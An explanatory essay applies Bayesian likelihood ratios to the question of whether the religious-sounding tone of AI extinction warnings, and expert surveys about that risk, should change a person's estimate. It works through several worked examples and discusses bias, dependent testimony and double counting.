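Maria thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone. A friend points out that the warnings sound like the Book of Revelation, which she had never noticed. She should estimate how likely people would be to describe the danger in religious-sounding terms if it were real, and how likely if it were not. Both figures should be high, since even the warning about the ozone layer fitted the religious pattern. Suppose she chooses 80% if the danger is real and 95% if it is not. She multiplies her odds of 1:9 by 80/95, or about 0.84, which gives odds of 0.84:9, a probability of about 8.6%.

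The 80% also limits how far this evidence could lower Maria's estimate. Even if every imaginary danger sounded religious, the ratio could not fall below 0.8, nor her estimate below about 8.2%. Lowering her estimate to 1% would require a ratio of one eleventh. People would then have to use religious-sounding language for at most 9% of real dangers on this scale, which is hard to believe when the threat is to everyone alive.

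Maria can check her figures by imagining that the warnings had contained no trace of religion. By her estimates, that would happen 20% of the time if the danger is real and 5% of the time if it is not. The ratio would then be 4, and her confidence that the danger is real should rise to about 31%. If that rise seems too large for a change of vocabulary, her two figures are too far apart, and even the drop to 8.6% is too big.

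### What AI researchers have said

Dennis believes in the danger because AI researchers do, so he needs to know what they have said. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the latest survey to ask them about extinction, collecting the answers in December 2024 and publishing them in September 2026. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people answered the question, and their median answer was 10% and their mean was 18%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered in the 2023 survey, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

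The 2023 question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the later one covered the same two outcomes. A researcher who expects people to survive under the permanent rule of machines would therefore give a high number without expecting extinction. The mean is well above the median because a minority gave very high figures. Dennis has heard from researchers in the field that there is a real chance of something terrible, and half of those who answered put that chance at 10% or less.

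Only about a tenth of the people whom AI Impacts contacted responded. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, said he declined to take part in an earlier round because many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If others declined for the same reason, the survey could overstate the field's worry a good deal. For example, if 300 of every 1,000 researchers were worried, and 15% of them replied but only 8% of the rest did, the replies would come from 45 worried researchers and 56 unworried ones. The worried would then make up about 45% of the sample but only 30% of the field.

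AI Impacts tried to prevent this by writing to every author it could contact from a set of leading publication venues, obscuring the topic in the invitation, and offering payment, according to its *FAQ*. Those steps help get people to open the survey, but they can't keep someone like Dietterich from leaving once he sees the questions. The sample may also lean the other way on some points. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

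Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worries them and found "a very different story" from the headlines about extinction. Both surveys can be right, because a researcher may put the chance of extinction at 10% when asked but otherwise seldom think about it.

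Dennis should still prefer a survey to the most striking individual opinions, because people who agree to interviews about AI risk, or go to public events about it, tend to be worried already. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI risk, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of the big AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer before anyone had spoken was between 40 and 60%, several times what the researchers had said.

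### Why many witnesses can count as few

Suppose Dennis would have given extinction a 5% chance before hearing from any expert. He reasons that if the danger is real, a large share of researchers will almost certainly be worried. If it isn't, there is still a 25% chance that they would be worried because they share something, such as a mistaken theory. Their worry is therefore about four times as likely if the danger is real, so his odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, a probability of about 17%.

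A critic then persuades him that many of these researchers absorbed end-times stories that would make them fear AI whatever the facts were. Dennis raises the 25% to 50%, so the ratio falls to 2, his odds become 2:19, and his estimate is about 10%. That increase is generous to the critic, since the evidence that religion makes researchers more afraid of AI is thin. Dennis is still more worried than he was before he heard from any expert.

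Hearing from more researchers of the same kind would not help Dennis. If a shared culture would have frightened all of them, a thousand worried researchers are no more surprising than a hundred, and the ratio stays at 2. The ratios of independent witnesses multiply, so three with a ratio of 4 each would have a combined ratio of 64 and take him from 5% to 77%. If he found one researcher who had come to the same fear without the shared culture, and whose word had a ratio of 4, his combined ratio would rise from 2 to 8 and his estimate from 10% to about 30%.

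*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides an extreme case of dependent witnesses. It reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 survey question. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which very likely included discussion of the survey itself. Their agreement is evidence of what people have written about AI, so it would be a mistake to count them as 241 more experts alongside the 1,489.

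The same ratio moves people to different places depending on where they start.

| Starting estimate | After noticing the resemblance (ratio 0.84) | After discounted testimony (ratio 2) | After full testimony (ratio 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 10% | 17% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 18% | 31% |
| 50% | 46% | 67% | 80% |

Two people can therefore agree completely about how strongly the religious origin counts as evidence and still disagree about the danger, because they started from different estimates. Those estimates depend on other things, including which base rates each person finds relevant.

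### When a discount is fair

Dennis halved the ratio because a critic told him that the experts were biased. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines what could justify such a step. He rejects the inference that, because one's own view is correct, well-informed opponents must be mistaken and only bias can explain why. That reasoning would let anyone dismiss every opponent, including those who know far more. A critic reasons this way if he says that extinction is absurd, so researchers who fear it must have been swayed by Revelation. Vavova's principle also rules this out because it requires independent evidence of error.

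It is better to name a particular cause of bias. Ballantyne borrows an example in which you are at a school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father. You can fairly give his opinion less weight. But suppose he is also a professional judge of such contests, specially trained to avoid favouritism. Ballantyne calls this an "enlightening" factor, one that tends to counteract the bias, and thinks we have to look for such factors before we discount anyone's opinion.

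A critic of the researchers therefore needs reason to think that end-times stories distort judgments about AI, that these researchers absorbed those stories, and that nothing has corrected the effect. Years of technical work might have corrected it. Leaving a church that repeatedly predicted the end of the world might also have done so, since someone who has been through that may recognise the pattern more quickly than most people.

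People are bad at this kind of search. Psychologists have found a "bias blind spot", which means that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves. We judge other people by what they do, but we look for our own bias by introspection, which usually doesn't reveal it. Ballantyne compares us to a pilot at high altitude whose brain may be short of oxygen. Her fuel calculations will seem fine to her either way, so she needs an oxygen detector rather than another check of her calculations. He describes two scientists who turned blue while studying the effect in a low-pressure chamber. When onlookers let the air back in, one of the scientists wrote an indignant note complaining that someone had turned the tap.

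The best-known remedy is to argue against one's own view, but this can leave people more convinced of it than before. Ballantyne concludes that we can discount our opponents much less often than we would like, and that we should hold controversial opinions with less confidence. This gives Dennis a reason to stay nearer 17% than 10% until someone produces evidence about the researchers. The conclusion applies equally to the researchers if they dismiss sceptics as complacent or paid by the industry.

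Ballantyne mentions in a footnote that testimony can deserve less weight even when nobody is biased. A juror knows that a lawyer will call experts who favour her side, so the juror may give their testimony less weight even if each expert is honest. The Palisade interviews deserve less weight for the same reason, whatever the twelve people interviewed grew up believing.

### A reader who has checked the premises

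Ines, the engineer who checked the five premises for herself, is in a different position. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky 2007) helps explain why. In one of its examples, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. If you have only their word, you should trust the geologist far more. But suppose each then gives you a full technical case, and the two cases are equally good. If you understand both and their references check out, the geologist's fame gives him at best a small advantage.

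To show why, Yudkowsky describes a garden sprinkler that is on for 10% of the night. When it is on, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. If all you know is that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and hearing that it is also night makes no difference, because night makes the pavement slippery only by way of the sprinkler. Knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the night:

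P(slippery | sprinkler, night) = P(slippery | sprinkler)

Experts are connected to the truth in a similar way. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who see those arguments come to believe it. Their belief is a sign that good arguments exist. Someone who already has all the arguments learns nothing more from it:

P(true | arguments, expert belief) = P(true | arguments)

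So if the experts' agreement didn't affect Ines's estimate, learning that they grew up with Revelation shouldn't change it either. If she reached 25% from her reading, she should stay there. The rule helps Yudkowsky, who wants people to accept the extinction argument, but anyone can check the sprinkler arithmetic without trusting him.

Yudkowsky's later essay *The Genetic Fallacy* mentions a stock example of the fallacy: "Flight is a religious idea, so the Wright Brothers must be liars". Once crowds had watched the Wrights fly, it didn't matter whether the idea of flight had come from religion. The evidence for premises 4 and 5 is much less clear, so their source still deserves some attention. Yudkowsky likes a reader's suggestion to call the proper use of an idea's source the "genetic heuristic".

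On his advice, Ines should also doubt her year of study if its conclusions matched everything her old church had said about the last days, except that machines now played the main part.

Even Ines has to rely partly on other people's judgment. Yudkowsky concedes that a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that an argument leaves out, and that judging a single step may take intuitions built only over decades of experience. A commenter on the 2007 essay adds that the arguments people publish are often a small fraction of what convinced them. In another comment, Yudkowsky says that so many observations bear on global warming that someone who tries to check them personally will do even worse than someone who tries to choose the right authority.

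Less expert readers face a harder problem. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Scott Alexander describes how he handles clever arguments that mainstream historians are wrong about the ancient world. He agrees that the argument makes complete sense but refuses to change his mind. He knows that in this field a false argument would sound just as convincing to him as a true one, so finding one convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1. Someone who finds the five premises persuasive may be in the same position. They could test this by asking a specialist for two versions of the case for premise 2, one with a serious error planted in it. A reader who can't identify the flawed version is still relying on experts, as Dennis is, even after reading a great deal.

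Many people will have checked some premises and taken the others on trust. Suppose Omar, a colleague of Ines, has examined premises 1 to 3 and gives each 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true. He gave premises 4 and 5 together only 20% until other researchers' testimony, with a ratio of 4, raised this to 50%. His estimate for the whole argument is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 26%. If he learns that a shared culture halves the ratio, his estimate for premises 4 and 5 falls to 33% and his estimate for the whole argument falls to about 17%, but his estimates for the three premises he checked stay the same.

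### How people weigh origins in experiments

Most people never do such calculations, but they may still respond to origins in roughly the right way. In *Because Hitler did it!*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) studied arguments that an idea must be bad because Hitler favoured it. The strength of such an argument depends on how much more likely Hitler was to adopt a bad policy than a good one. If he had adopted 60% of bad policies and 20% of good ones, he would have been three times as likely to adopt a bad one, and someone who was 50% confident that a policy was bad should become 75% confident on learning that he adopted it. If the two percentages were equal, learning this should not change their confidence.

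Harris and colleagues ran three experiments. In two of them, they used probabilities stated by the participants to calculate how convincing each argument ought to seem. In the third, they used frequencies they had given the participants. The participants' ratings generally matched the calculations closely, although the researchers had not adjusted any numbers to improve the fit. People can evidently treat a bad association as evidence and give it about the weight that their other beliefs imply. Those beliefs may still be wrong. Someone convinced that religious stories produce almost nothing but false alarms will find the remark about Revelation very persuasive, and will be reasoning consistently.

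Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, asked 439 college students, and then 199 adults in a second experiment, to read scientific claims and rate their attitudes towards them. Each claim came with an attack on the evidence, an attack on the scientist who made the claim, or both. Accusing the scientist of a conflict of interest lowered belief about as much as attacking the evidence did. The effects were moderate in size, and the second experiment produced nearly the same results.

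Attacks on a scientist's education, or on his reputation among other scientists, did not have this effect, according to PsyPost (2018). So participants were reacting to signs that a scientist might have a motive to mislead them, which is sensible when they have only his word to go on. Giving a conflict of interest as much weight as a flaw in the evidence looks excessive, because the conflict only makes a flaw more likely. But Barnes and colleagues did not calculate how far belief should have fallen, so their results cannot show that anyone overreacted.

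Neither group of researchers tested the charge that a belief sounds religious. The phrase "doomsday cult" may do little to change listeners' minds if they hear it as a remark about reputation, but if they hear it as a claim that the speaker has stopped caring about evidence, it may sway them as much as an objection to one of the premises. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind gave viewers of the Palisade interviews an even better reason for suspicion by reminding them that an AI company pays her.

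### Common mistakes

An easy mistake is to apply the same discount several times. Dennis might halve his ratio of 4 because the researchers grew up with end-times stories, halve it again because their warnings sound like prophecy, and halve it a third time because prophecies fail. He would be using much the same information each time, since the upbringing is supposed to explain why the warnings sound like prophecy, and that resemblance is the reason for considering failed prophecies. His ratio would fall to 0.5 and his estimate to 2.6%, which is lower than the 5% he held before any expert spoke. Ending up below 5% is a good sign of double counting, because learning that an expert's testimony is worthless should only return him to 5%. Maria would make a similar mistake if she had already allowed for the religious tone of the warnings when she settled on 10%, and then lowered her estimate for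 it again.

Worried readers do the same thing in the other direction. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was echoing his former colleague Jacob Coxon, and either man may have answered the AI Impacts survey. A reader who multiplies likelihood ratios for Coxon, Hubinger and the survey can become nearly certain of extinction from what may be little more than one piece of evidence.

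Another mistake is to discount only one side. Suppose Dennis hears worried experts, with a ratio of 4, and equally impressive unworried ones, with a ratio of 1/4. The two cancel, and he stays at 5%. If he halves only the worried experts' ratio because of their culture, the combined ratio is 1/2 and he drops to 2.6%. But the unworried experts may have absorbed a faith in progress, or own shares in AI companies. If that weakens their testimony to the same degree, their ratio becomes 1/2 and he returns to 5%. The bias blind spot makes this mistake easy to make, because readers rarely think the side they agree with needs a discount.

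People also treat a lower probability as if it were no risk. Maria's estimate fell from 10% to 8.6%, which is still about one chance in twelve. A family told that the chance of a gas explosion in their house tonight was 8.6% instead of 10% would still sleep somewhere else. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, called that figure "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. Researchers can hold that view without thinking that disaster is likely. What to do about a 10% risk depends on what would be lost by slowing down and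 whether a slowdown would work, and the origin of the fear has no bearing on either.
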